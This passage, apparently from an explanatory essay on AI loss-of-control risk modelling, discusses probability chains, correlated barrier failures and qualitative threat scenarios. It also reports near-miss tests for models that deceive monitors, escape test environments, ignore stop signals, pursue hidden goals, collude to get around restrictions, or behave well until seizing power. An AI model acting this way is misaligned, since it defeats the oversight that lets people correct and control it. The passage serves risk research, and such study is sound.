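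Carlsmith also points out that some arguments need many things to be true, and that combining them into fewer premises can hide this. A three-premise version of the argument still gave about 5%, although Carlsmith was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. Carlsmith accepts that the 5% is a lower bound because it leaves out some routes to catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two for them, but doubts that they account for more than half of the risk. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the objection about correlation, and considered raising the fifth premise's probability because a world that has suffered $1 trillion of damage may already be close to losing control.

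Kaufman defends multiplication by pointing to businesses that estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sale. The method works well for these businesses, which can check each stage against thousands of customers and correct their figures, but nobody can do that for the last steps of a catastrophe.

Long chains can also exaggerate risk. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers are competent. Multiplying their chances of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of disaster. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without all three, which is the missing-routes objection applied to survival instead of catastrophe. An analyst can guard against both errors by writing one chain for catastrophe and another for survival. If the two totals don't add up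 to 100%, at least one chain is wrong.

The objection is particularly damaging to the bow-tie model, which assumes that barriers fail independently. An AI clever enough to deceive its monitors may also be able to escape its test environment. If the barriers against each threat fail together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the chance of losing control, calculated from the same most likely values, rises from 12.4% to 38%. The modellers acknowledge that they may have underestimated correlated failures.

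### Modelling loss of control without a total

SaferAI has not followed its nine cyberattack models with one for loss of control. Krys agreed with Fabien on LessWrong that loss of control is very different from nuclear accidents, and said that SaferAI was pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature". Touzet and colleagues had already noted that some risks suit qualitative measures better than quantitative ones.

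Later work has left this largely unchanged. Jackson, Raman and colleagues, including Krys and others from SaferAI, drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They cover only parts of loss of control and don't propose a complete numerical model for any risk. They explain that the failures of general-purpose AI are hard to list in advance because it has so many abilities and works in such varied settings.

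Qualitative work can still produce long lists. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used STPA, a method for finding unsafe instructions in a control system, with a language model helping to write the scenarios. This produced about 250 scenarios, which the researchers found far too detailed to work with, so they had another instance of the model group them into about 30. In one, a supervisor who has seen a system perform well for a long time stops checking its work. In another, an AI agent is so inclined to finish its task that it ignores a signal to stop.

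Developers can use such scenarios to decide what to test, even though the scenarios have no probabilities. For example, a developer could insert known errors into an AI system's work and count how many the supervisors catch. If the supervisors catch 95% in the first month and 60% in the sixth, the developer has measured a step towards losing control without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

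Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) focuses on companies that use AI to automate their own AI research. A developer can watch for the early steps of that scenario before releasing anything. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests borrowing intelligence agencies' practice of listing warning signs in advance and then monitoring for them.

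### What near misses and tests can check

Researchers can test some steps of these models separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides an argument like Carlsmith's into narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some will seek power to achieve their goals. Researchers can look for both traits in laboratory tests without risking a catastrophe.

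Near misses provide evidence of the same kind. Suppose a scenario requires five steps and an analyst gives each a 50% chance, which makes the whole scenario about 3% likely. An incident then shows that AI agents can complete the first two steps, getting out of a test environment and coordinating an attack. If the analyst now treats both steps as certain, this one incident quadruples the estimate to 12.5%, but the estimate still depends on three steps that nobody has observed.

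People's response to near misses is another step that researchers can observe. Carlsmith thinks that frightening failures might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and cites the reaction to nuclear accidents. Soares expects governments to waste such warnings and believes they did so with the coronavirus pandemic. Each new incident gives some evidence about who is right, though the response to a small failure may not predict the response to a huge one.

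Contained experiments can supply more cases than accidents do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scored 13 AI models for risky behaviour and then tested them in 20 simulated scenarios, five for each of four dangers: changing themselves beyond authorised limits, sabotaging rival agents, pursuing hidden goals, and working together to get around restrictions. The scores correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed. The result is useful, but with only 13 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95.

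A high correlation means that the score ranks models well, but it doesn't show how often they fail outside the laboratory. If every model failed ten times as often in real use as in the simulations, the correlation with the score would be the same. The researchers chose the four dangers from earlier writing on loss of control, so the experiment could show that the score predicts those dangers but could not reveal any others.

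Safe behaviour in a test is less informative than dangerous behaviour. An AI system that escapes from a test environment shows that this step in a scenario is possible, but one that doesn't escape may have recognised the test. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe raised this concern. Jackson and colleagues treat benchmark scores mainly as evidence that an ability exists, not as evidence of how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Touzet and colleagues add that a system's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to establish how it will behave elsewhere.

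Near misses can also expose gaps in the list of scenarios, but a lack of surprises doesn't show that the list is complete. Lewis and colleagues could at least expect reactors to give warning signs, since a valve can't deliberately conceal a fault. Carlsmith points out that an AI system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of getting caught. Ten years without surprises would therefore be weaker evidence that a list of AI catastrophes is complete than that a list of reactor accidents is.
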